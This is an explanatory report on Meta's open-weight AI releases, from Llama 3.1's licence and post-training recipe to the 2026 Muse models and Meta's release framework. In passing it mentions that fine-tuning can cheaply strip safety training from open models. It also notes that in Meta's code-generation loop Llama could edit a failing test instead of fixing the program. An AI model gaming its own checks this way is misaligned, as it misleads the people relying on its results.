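# Meta's changing position on open AI models, from Llama 3 to Muse

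## Open weights, recipes and Meta's 2024 case for openness

Meta gave away the weights of its Llama language models in 2023 and 2024. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the whole industry should release its models' weights too. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025), and in April 2026 the company launched a flagship model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights. Meta released the weights of the small Muse Glimmer models in August 2026 and those of the much larger Muse Spark Open in October (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), but it is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, *Meta expands its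 AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

### What a developer can publish

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Post-training covers all the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Distillation means training one model on the outputs, or the output probabilities, of a stronger one. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta used distillation to make Muse Glimmer, which runs on a laptop, from the larger Muse Spark.

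After training a model, a developer can publish or withhold its weights, training recipe, training data and code, which are useful to different people. With the weights, outsiders can run the model on their own machines and train it further on their own data. The licence determines what they may legally do with it. A recipe describes how the model was trained, including the stages, data mix, settings and order of steps. Another team can try the same method on a different model without using the original weights. With the training data, outsiders can check what the model learned from and whether test questions had leaked into it. With the code, they don't have to guess at details the recipe leaves vague.

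An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever its licence and whether or not its training data are public. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and recipe, so that others can reproduce it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its maker's products or a paid interface.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) grades releases more finely, using three classes based on which of 17 components are released. The lowest class requires the model's architecture, its final weights, a technical report, test results and short descriptions of the model and data. With these, outsiders can use and modify a model but can't confirm its maker's claims. The middle class adds the code for training and evaluation, so outsiders can test those claims. Only the top class, which adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and snapshots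 of the weights from partway through training, makes full reproduction possible. Under the framework, a release whose licence restricts use doesn't qualify for even the lowest class, however complete it is.

People disagree about how useful the weights are on their own. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, argues that without the data and training code, outsiders cannot find where a bias entered a model and can contribute only "superficial fine-tuning". The first point is hard to deny, but the second seems too harsh, since anyone who has a model's weights from before post-training can redo that entire stage with a decent recipe.

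### Llama and the label "open source"

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 for research only, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. In practice, Matt Rickard wrote in *Why Did Meta Open-Source Llama 2?*, anyone who could click a download link could get it. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 with permission for commercial use, and Llama 3 in April 2024. On July 23, 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 with an unusually detailed paper on how it had trained the models. The largest version has 405 billion parameters (another word for weights). According to Fortune (2024), Llama had mostly caught up with its closed rivals in speed and accuracy by that summer.

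Meta called these models open source. The Open Source Initiative has told it to stop, twice, and the reasons lie in the licence. Under Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024), people may use, copy, modify and redistribute the model without paying, but with two large exceptions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". Everyone else must keep to an acceptable use policy that rules out, among many other things, military applications, uses involving illegal drugs and controlled substances, and the operation of critical infrastructure. (The agreement also attaches a naming condition to models that people train on Llama's outputs.)

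In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, written about Llama 2, the Open Source Initiative found that the licence's user limit and use policy breach points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition, which forbid discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour. It defended the rule about fields by arguing that nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for, and that Linux ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets because no licence prevented it. The initiative did not dispute Meta's right to hold back competitors, but it objected to Meta calling the result open source. It repeated the verdict for the Llama 3 series in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. The Free Software Foundation advised people not to use Llama 3.1 at all, according to Slashdot's *FSF*.

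The user limit restricts fewer companies than the figure suggests, because it applies to a company's size on the release date. A start-up that passes 700 million users years later keeps its rights to that version. The clause is aimed at firms that were already very large, and Fortune (2023) named Snapchat, then at 750 million users, as one it would affect. The use policy, by contrast, applies to companies of any size. For example, it bars an electricity company from using Llama to help operate its grid.

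A better licence alone would not make Llama open source. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, also requires a developer to release the training software, the parameters and all the training data that it can legally share. OSPO Alliance (2025) lists Llama as failing this test and two research models, OLMo and Amber, as passing. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that even this definition is far too lax, because it allows secret training data, and for a neural network "the training data is the source code". By either standard, Llama is only an open-weight model.

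### The letter of July 2024: Linux and the developers

Zuckerberg published "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" on the day Llama 3.1 came out. He argued that openness is good for developers, Meta and the world. He began with the history of Linux, which Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* (2024) retells. Big technology companies once invested heavily in their own closed versions of the Unix operating system, but Linux won out because it was free, developers could change its code and volunteers kept fixing it. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in a similar way.

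The comparison with Linux is weaker than it looks. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can read the code responsible, correct it and send the correction back to be included in the next version for everyone. Nobody can read a model's 405 billion weights that way. White and colleagues class weights as data and doubt that software licences even suit them. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, made a similar point in remarks cited by Columbia Journalism Review, saying that open source works well for operating systems but that people cannot scrutinise AI models in the same way. Improvements also flow back less easily. Someone who fine-tunes Llama gets a private variant, and Meta has no routine way to incorporate thousands of these into its next model. The analogy works better for the software around the weights, such as programs for running models cheaply, because that software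 is ordinary code.

Zuckerberg told developers that open models offered control, privacy, lower cost and freedom from lock-in. Most of these benefits follow from having a copy of the weights. A hospital can run the model on its own servers and keep patient records in the building. A firm can adapt the model to its own work, and no supplier can raise its price, alter it or withdraw it. When several hosting companies offer the same weights, they have to compete on price.

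The privacy argument was weaker for the largest Llama, though. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Many developers would have had to rent machines from a cloud company and send their data there, although they could choose the company and leave it later. Open weights also freed developers from lock-in only for the model they already had. Zuckerberg wrote that Llama would become the industry standard by being "open generation after generation", but the licence did not oblige Meta to keep releasing new models, so a business that planned on free upgrades was relying on Meta to continue.

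### What Meta stood to gain

Zuckerberg was unusually frank about Meta's own interest in openness. He said that building Meta's services within Apple's platform limits had been a formative experience, and he complained of Apple's fees, its "arbitrary rules" and the products it had blocked. Open models, he argued, would prevent any competitor from putting Meta in that position again. He also thought a release would give little away, because he expected rivals to have comparable models anyway. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* (Shibu, 2024) quotes his claim that releasing models "doesn't undercut" Meta's revenue, since selling access to AI was not Meta's business.

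His precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its designs for servers and data centres. Suppliers standardised on the designs, prices fell, and Meta saved billions of dollars. I think most readers would agree that this is a closer parallel than Linux, because it concerns Meta's own costs and doesn't require a community of volunteers.

Analysts saw further motives. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can sell AI along with the computing power they rent out. Columbia Journalism Review explained that Meta, which has no cloud business, gains when other companies' clouds carry its model. In Stratechery's *Meta and Open*, Ben Thompson argued that Meta's advertising business sells attention and needs a great deal of content to attract it, and that cheap AI for everybody means more content. On this account, Meta needs many good models to be available but does not need to have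 the best one. Thompson also quoted Zuckerberg telling an interviewer that if outsiders found ways to run models 10% more efficiently, Meta would save billions or tens of billions of dollars. But in the same interview Zuckerberg said, "We don't tend to open source our product."

None of this makes the argument wrong. Self-interest was a good reason to believe that Meta meant it. But it also made the policy depend on facts about Meta in 2024:

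- Meta earned its money from advertising and did not charge for access to models.
- Rivals had models about as good, so a release cost little.
- The model was infrastructure behind Meta's products and not itself the product.

In *Mark Zuckerberg's "Thoughts on Open Source AI"*, M.G. Siegler accepted that Zuckerberg's point about competition applied to "this particular arms race" but expected the race to slow eventually. He also noted at the time that Zuckerberg never explained how Meta would make money from AI. Jewish World Review reported that by August 2026 Meta had turned to models that it could keep proprietary and charge people to use.

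### Power, China and weights that nobody can take back

Zuckerberg promised that open models would benefit the world by keeping power from collecting in a few companies and by making AI safer. He had to persuade lawmakers as well as developers. TIME noted that California's SB 1047 and the federal ENFORCE Act, both then under debate, would have limited what companies like Meta could release. He was partly right about power, because free weights let many more people use a model, but only those with the computers, data and know-how can make the next one. A published recipe passes on some of that know-how, which weights alone do not.

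Zuckerberg argued that closing models to keep them from China "will not work", because China is good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies guard their secrets poorly. He concluded that closed development would leave the leading models with a few big firms and America's adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI replied in TIME that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can steal the technology easily and proposes "to just give it to them for free". Miotti's reply doesn't address the start-ups and universities, which would lose something under closed development. But Zuckerberg's argument depends on theft staying easy, which companies can partly prevent by improving their security, whereas releasing a model gives it to every laboratory in China at once, including those that could not have stolen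 it.

Zuckerberg treated accidents and misuse as separate safety risks. He argued that openness reduces accidents because more people can examine and repair a system. This is partly true, since outsiders can test an open-weight model as much as they like, but they cannot look through its training data. On misuse, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, replied that not all large actors are benevolent and that authoritarian states would probably use Llama for their own ends. Miotti objected that defence may be harder than attack regardless of each side's computing power, since a virus can spread in days and a treatment can take years to deploy.

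Zuckerberg's argument does not change the fact that once people have copied *open weights*, the developer cannot recall them, monitor their use or switch them off. With a paid interface, the developer can cut off an abuser. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can trivially disable any safety tools that sit outside the model, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to remove safeguards. One team undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, according to the survey of such attacks in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

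Zuckerberg replied that Meta tests its models before release, and that they should be compared with what a person can already find through a search engine. If a model adds little to that, it matters less that nobody can recall it once its weights are public. This position was defensible in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that year that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grew. Meta would likewise have to repeat the search-engine comparison for each stronger model, because the result depends on what that model can do.

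## How Llama 3 was post-trained

Meta described how it trained Llama 3.1 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its post-training method predates the widespread use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on its own attempts at tasks whose answers a program can check. Meta deliberately kept the method simple because it believed more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale.

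Meta started from a pre-trained model and ran six rounds of post-training. In each round it did the following:

1. It collected new human judgments of the models' responses and trained a reward model, which scores responses, on all the judgments so far.
2. It generated many responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score (rejection sampling).
3. It trained the language model to imitate those responses and other chosen examples (supervised finetuning, or SFT).
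4. It trained the result on pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimization, or DPO).

The strongest models from each round generated much of the training data for the next. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have started from the pre-trained model each time, so later rounds benefited more from better data than from training carried over from earlier ones.

### Human preferences and the reward model

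Annotators held conversations with Llama models. At each turn they compared responses from two different models, which Meta had often trained on different data so that the responses would vary. They picked the better response and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". For some prompts they also improved the chosen response, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to fix. The edited response then ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Meta trained only on pairs rated in the top two steps of the scale.

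The reward model is a pre-trained Llama adapted to give a response a score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard loss for training one:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A one-point lead for the chosen response over the rejected one corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person would prefer it. Training raises the scores of the responses people chose relative to those they rejected. For Llama 2, Meta had added a margin to this loss that required a wider gap for stronger preferences. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

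### Rejection sampling and supervised finetuning

For each prompt the annotators had written, Meta sampled between 10 and 30 responses, usually from the best model of the previous round, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The best response is usually better than a typical one, so a model that learns to imitate it improves on average. In later rounds, Meta also added instructions about tone, style and formatting when generating responses.

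In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict each word of the target response, and the words of the prompt don't count towards the loss. Meta trained its largest models for 8,500 to 9,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which sets how far each update moves the weights. According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), models rather than people generated the "vast majority" of the SFT examples.

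Early rounds of synthetic text were full of emojis, exclamation points and phrases like "I'm sorry", which Meta cut back. Meta then scored examples for quality with both the reward model and a Llama model, and kept those that the reward model ranked in the top quarter or the Llama model gave full marks. The two methods often disagreed, but Meta combined them because this found the most good examples in an internal test. It also favoured harder examples and removed near-duplicates.

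### Direct preference optimization

SFT shows a model what to write but gives it no examples of what to avoid. When Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained a Llama 2 model only on correct solutions to maths problems, the probability of the incorrect solutions went up as well. DPO uses both responses in a pair. It compares the model in training with a frozen earlier copy, the reference model, and asks how much more or less likely each response has become:

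gain(y) = log π(y) − log π₀(y)

loss = −log σ(β × [gain(chosen) − gain(rejected)])

π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π₀(y) is the reference model's probability for the same response, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. Meta set β to 0.1 and again used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

In an invented example, the chosen response has gained 2 in log-probability over the reference model, and the rejected one has lost 3. The gap is 5, and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before training, both changes were zero and the loss was 0.69, so the model has improved. The next update also makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It is weaker than the first because its strength depends on how far the sigmoid is from 1, which means that pairs the model ranks wrongly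 produce the strongest updates.

But the loss depends only on the gap. If the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen by 3 and that of the rejected one by 8, the loss would still be 0.47, even though the model had become less likely to write the good response. Pang and colleagues found that under plain DPO, the log-probability of the chosen solutions did fall during training. They added a second term, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, which grows whenever that response becomes less likely. After one round of training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on grade-school maths problems, accuracy was 61.8% with plain DPO and 73.1% with the extra term. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) describes the term as an anchor for the chosen response while DPO widens the gap.

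Meta adopted this term with a weight of 0.2, whereas Pang and colleagues had used 1. Meta reported that the term stabilised training, preserved the format of responses and kept the probability of the chosen responses from falling.

Meta's other change was to mask formatting tokens, which show who is speaking and where a message ends, so that they were left out of the DPO loss. Because these tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, DPO training pushes the probability of the same token both up and down. Meta suspected that this conflict was why some models repeated themselves at the end of a response or broke off abruptly.

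At each stage (reward modeling, SFT and DPO), Meta also trained several versions with different data or settings and averaged their weights into one model.

### Why Meta chose DPO over PPO

The established alternative to DPO was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method. Under PPO, the model generates new responses throughout training, a reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. This usually requires running the model in training alongside a reference copy, the reward model and a "critic" model that estimates how well a response is going. According to *LlamaRL* (2025), Meta's later paper on its reinforcement learning software, PPO on the 405-billion-parameter model needs at least 512 Nvidia H100 chips. DPO needs no critic, no reward model during the update and no new responses in the middle of training.

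Meta tried PPO and similar methods and found that DPO took less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Meta published no figures for the comparison, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was or how well Meta had tuned PPO. Meta was also using DPO on much larger models than those in the original experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, which had up to 6 billion parameters.

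Later work at Meta suggests that the main weakness of ordinary DPO is that it trains on responses generated before training starts. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from the finished 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and varied how often the model generated new responses to learn from. With all responses generated in advance, DPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, from 27.3% to 53.2%. When the model generated new responses at every step, the win rate reached 83.1%, compared with 75.2% for GRPO, a newer relative of PPO. Refreshing the responses only every ten steps gave 81.6%.

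Meta's 2024 recipe partly allowed for this. The reward model trained on all the preference data to date, but DPO trained mainly on the latest batches, whose responses came from models close to the one in training. Six refreshes are still far fewer than one every ten steps would give, so the model probably performed somewhat worse than it could have. That may have been reasonable for a model of 405 billion parameters, given the tools Meta had at the time. The *LlamaRL* software later ran reinforcement learning on a model of that size up to 10.7 times faster than an earlier type of system.

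### What was in the data

Meta published the mix of both datasets as percentages:

| Category | Human preference comparisons | SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | – | 8.1% |
| Long context | – | 0.1% |

People mostly judged ordinary conversation. Code, reasoning and tool use make up a much larger share of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data than of the data people judged. In those areas, Meta could generate examples by machine and often check them by machine too.

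When Meta finetuned Llama 3 only on short examples, the model lost much of the ability to handle long documents that it had gained in pre-training. Because few annotators will read a 100-page document to write one question, Meta had earlier Llama models write questions and summaries for long texts. A mix with just 0.1% of these examples gave the best balance between long and short tasks. They average about 38,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 846 for the whole dataset, so they make up roughly 5% of the text. Meta could then use only short examples in DPO without harming performance on long tasks.

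Meta wanted the model to decline factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. It took a passage from the pre-training data, had Llama write a question about it, sampled several answers without showing the passage, and had Llama check the answers against the passage. Where the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Meta generated a refusal as the training example. For safety, Meta included both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, so that the model would learn to refuse only the harmful ones. The smallest model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach similar results.

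### Code that had to run

Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for SFT. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models improved markedly when trained on examples from a larger, better model. The 405B had no larger Llama to learn from, and training it on its own outputs didn't help and sometimes made it worse. This makes sense because training a model on everything it writes also reinforces its errors, so it needs some outside signal to separate good outputs from bad ones.

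For code, that signal came from running the programs. Meta's loop worked like this:

1. Llama reads a random snippet of real code and invents a programming problem inspired by it.
2. It writes a solution, with its reasoning in the comments.
3. Ordinary software checks the solution for syntax errors and other common faults.
4. Llama writes tests for the solution, and Meta runs them in an isolated environment.
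5. If anything fails, Llama sees the error messages and tries again.
6. Only dialogues that end with every check passed go into the training data.

About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected in this way. The loop produced about a million dialogues. It did not guarantee correct code, since Llama also wrote the tests and, when a program failed one, could change the test instead of the program. Meta acknowledged that it was only approximating correctness. Even so, running the code produced error messages, which gave the model information it could not have supplied by itself.

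About 1.2 million more dialogues covered tasks such as explaining and documenting code, where running a program is less useful for checking the answer. For example, Llama wrote an explanation of a piece of code, then tried to rebuild the code from the explanation alone. It compared the result with the original, and Meta kept the examples that scored best. Meta also had Llama translate programs from common languages such as Python into less common ones such as PHP.

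Meta treated maths similarly. Llama wrote several step-by-step solutions to each problem, and Meta kept those with the right final answer. It trained additional reward models to detect solutions with faulty steps. Meta was already relying on checkable answers in 2024, but it used them to select examples for the model to imitate, not as a reward during training.

### How close the 405B came to the frontier

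The finished model was roughly level with the best closed models of the time. These are some of the scores that Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, in percent:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, with written reasoning) | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 88.6 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
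| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

Some of these differences mean little. HumanEval is a small test, and Meta put the margin of error on its own score at almost 5 points. The 8-point deficit to Claude on GPQA is harder to dismiss. Meta also had people compare responses to about 7,000 prompts, which it kept hidden from the teams building the model. Llama did about as well as an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and had mixed results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It trailed Claude in coding and reasoning.

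### What Meta kept back

Meta released the weights of all three sizes, both before and after post-training, along with tools for filtering unsafe inputs and outputs. It did not release the human preference data, the SFT examples, the reward model or code to run the whole pipeline. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.1* entry notes that Meta's repository contains code only for running the model, and finds "no information available on instruction-tuning". That is fair about the data but understates what the paper discloses, which includes the order of the steps, the main settings and a good deal about how Meta made its examples.

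Meta is vague even about the size of the datasets. It mentions "millions" of human instructions and preference judgments but gives the mix only in percentages. *Llama 3.1 8B*, the page that accompanies the download, describes the finetuning data as public instruction datasets plus over 25 million synthetic examples. A team planning its own version therefore couldn't tell how many preference judgments to pay for.

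Meta also doesn't give the batch size for SFT or the number of steps for DPO. It says its likelihood term is similar to the one from Pang and colleagues. They divided theirs by the length of the response, but Meta doesn't say whether it did the same. Responses in Meta's preference data average 284 tokens, so for a response of that length, a wrong guess would make the term 284 times too strong or too weak.

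A reader with enough computing power could still carry out the method. The released pre-trained weights saved them nearly all of the 30.84 million GPU hours Meta spent training the 405B model. They could collect their own preference data, train a reward model and follow the remaining steps. The coding loop was even easier to copy, because it needs only a capable model, some code snippets and a computer to run the tests. Meta had also changed its licence to let developers train other models on Llama's outputs, so the 405B model could write the training examples. By November 2024, *Tülu 3*, an open project, had post-trained the Llama 3.1 base models with its own published data and code and surpassed Meta's own post-trained versions.

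However, nobody outside Meta could rebuild those finished versions or find out which parts of the recipe had made them good. A researcher would have to repeat the comparison on Meta's data to check whether DPO beat PPO, or whether 0.2 was the right weight for the likelihood term.

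## How Meta narrowed its open releases in 2025 and partly resumed them in 2026

On April 5, 2025, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. It also announced a third, Behemoth, with about 2 trillion parameters, which it said was still in training. Meta never released Behemoth. Fortune (2026) wrote that critics had "widely panned" Llama 4 as a dud.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

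LMArena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers to the same question and asking which is better. Meta advertised a second-place LMArena score for Maverick, but the score came from an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd. Meta's launch post labelled the first version experimental, but the score was still misleading because most readers assume that a published score describes the model on offer.

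Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, said this was "simply not true" and blamed the models' uneven performance on early faults in how hosting companies had set them up. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. His account supports the complaint about LMArena and suggests the practice went beyond LMArena, but it is not evidence that Meta trained on test questions.

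Open weights helped outsiders catch the discrepancy because anyone could download Maverick and see that it behaved differently from the model on the leaderboard.

Zuckerberg then reorganised all of Meta's AI work under a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* (Goldman, 2025) called the move a risky, multibillion-dollar bet. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, largely to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) traces the rebuild to the failure of Llama 4. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) had given a slightly different cause, Meta's loss of its lead in open-weight models to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The two accounts fit together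 well enough, since Llama 4 was Meta's chance to regain that lead.

### The July 2025 letter

On July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg set out the new unit's aim in a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted to give everyone their own superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability, and to share its benefits as broadly as possible. But he wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta would have to work hard to reduce them and be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not name the risks or say what kind of model would be too dangerous to release.

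Siegler responded with "Bye bye open source" and predicted that Meta would keep saying nothing had changed. Meta did tell reporters that its position had not changed, that it had never released everything it developed, and that it would continue to train a mix of open and closed models.

Meta had a point on safety. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) noted that Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to release a model openly. In the letter, he mainly signalled that he now expected to use this exception.

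His safety rule was the same as in 2024, but his remarks to investors the same day are harder to reconcile with what he had said then. On Meta's earnings call, he again said that his thinking had not particularly changed, but also that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use and that Meta was wrestling with whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. This undercut one of his main commercial arguments for openness from a year earlier, that a release gives rivals very little.

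### Closed in April, partly open by October

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. People could use it in Meta's products, and selected partners were offered a preview of an API. Meta did not release the weights but said it hoped to open later versions. In Meta's own tests, according to Fortune, the model was competitive with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on many tasks but did not beat them across the board, and outsiders could not download it to check these results as they could with Meta's earlier open models.

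These are the language models that Meta has released in the series since then:

| Date (2026) | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| By August 10 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first; Meta promised to open a version |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Open |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
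| October 15 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Open |

On August 10, Zuckerberg announced the return to open weights in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay. He argued that the main danger from AI is that a few companies, governments or individuals, or an AI itself, will control the most powerful systems. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applied the same reasoning to hacking, arguing that a single owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems. Axios' *Zuckerberg* quotes him as "personally more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

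In the essay, Zuckerberg also gives a reason for the gap in open releases that is unrelated to safety. He wrote that Meta would resume releasing "some" open source models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running." This suggests that for part of the time Meta had nothing ready that it wanted to release.

Meta published Muse Glimmer the same day under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It also promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Muse Spark Open, which seems to be that version under a new name, appeared on October 15, more than nine weeks later. Meanwhile, Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would release the weights, as Constantin reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

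Meta launched Muse Wonder three days before Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the two Wonder models as the company's most capable. Developers can reach the standard model through a paid interface, but only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding tool, can use Muse Wonder Full. Constantin's *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026) reports that on launch day Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Kitson reports that Wang soon settled the question by saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives.

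Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date. Less than seven weeks later, on December 1, Amazon released Ergo, which Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranked as the best American open-weight model.

### How Meta decides whether a model is safe to release

Meta published a new version of its release rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, alongside Muse Spark in April 2026. The rules cover three kinds of catastrophe: cyberattacks, chemical and biological attacks, and loss of human control over AI. Meta first rates the risk a model would pose without safeguards.

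- A model is "moderate or lower" if it could not substantially contribute to any of the disasters Meta has described. Meta may release it.
- A model is "high" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one. Meta may release it only after safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate.
- A model is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a disaster, or if it would be the essential factor in one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned release. Meta may continue only once it has brought the risk down.

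To assess cyberattack risk, Meta starts with simple hacking exercises and gives the model ten attempts at each. Meta rates the model as moderate risk or lower if its success rate stays below 75% in every category. Otherwise, Meta provisionally treats the model as high risk and holds it back until completing harder tests, such as having it break into a realistic company network without setting off an alarm.

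Meta tests a model more severely when it plans to release the weights. It assumes that attackers will retrain the model, so it trains the model on dangerous subjects itself to estimate how capable it could become. But many of the safeguards that can lower a model's risk rating from "high" to "moderate" teach it to refuse. For example, Meta might accept a risky model that gives safe responses to at least 80% of the questions in a test on biological weapons, and to 40% when testers use common tricks to get round its refusals. Those figures mean little once users have the weights, because they can train the refusals away. Meta should therefore base its decision on an open release almost entirely on the rating before safeguards.

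Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public. It reported "strong safeguards" and said that the model met the thresholds for release under its rules, by then called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The announcement did not include the model's risk rating before safeguards, and Meta promised to publish the full evaluation report later. If the rating was moderate, the model did not need the extra training to qualify for release, but if it was high, Meta relied at least partly on protections that a competent user can remove. Outsiders would want to know the rating before the release, since Meta cannot take the weights back afterwards.

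The April rules are stricter than the February 2025 version in one way and more permissive in another. Under the old version, Meta mainly assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The Center for AI Policy objected that nobody could tell what "uniquely" meant, for instance when a rival's model or a few human experts could provide the same help. Meta now assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute", which should cover more models. But it changed the instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the one for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

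Under the April rules, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk makes the final decision. The chief AI officer, Wang, also runs the unit that builds the models. In the August essay, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them, because he did not think that he or anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. This would be a more independent check, but Zuckerberg controls Meta and can replace its directors. He also did not say whether the board could block a release that failed its review. When Meta released Muse Spark Open two months later, it cited its framework but did not mention the board.

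### Safety, money and China

Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason in July 2025, and Wang gave it again in October 2026. Safety may well explain some of the caution over Muse Wonder, but it explains the handling of Muse Spark less well. Meta kept that model closed in April and six months later openly released what seems to be an improved version of it. If the first version had been too dangerous to release, extra safety training that users can undo would not have made the second one safe. A defender of Meta could reply that six months gave it time for testing, and that strong Chinese open models had appeared anyway, so one more added little risk. That argument is reasonable, but it makes the safety of a release depend heavily on what competitors have already published, so it would justify releasing a model only after other developers had released comparable ones.

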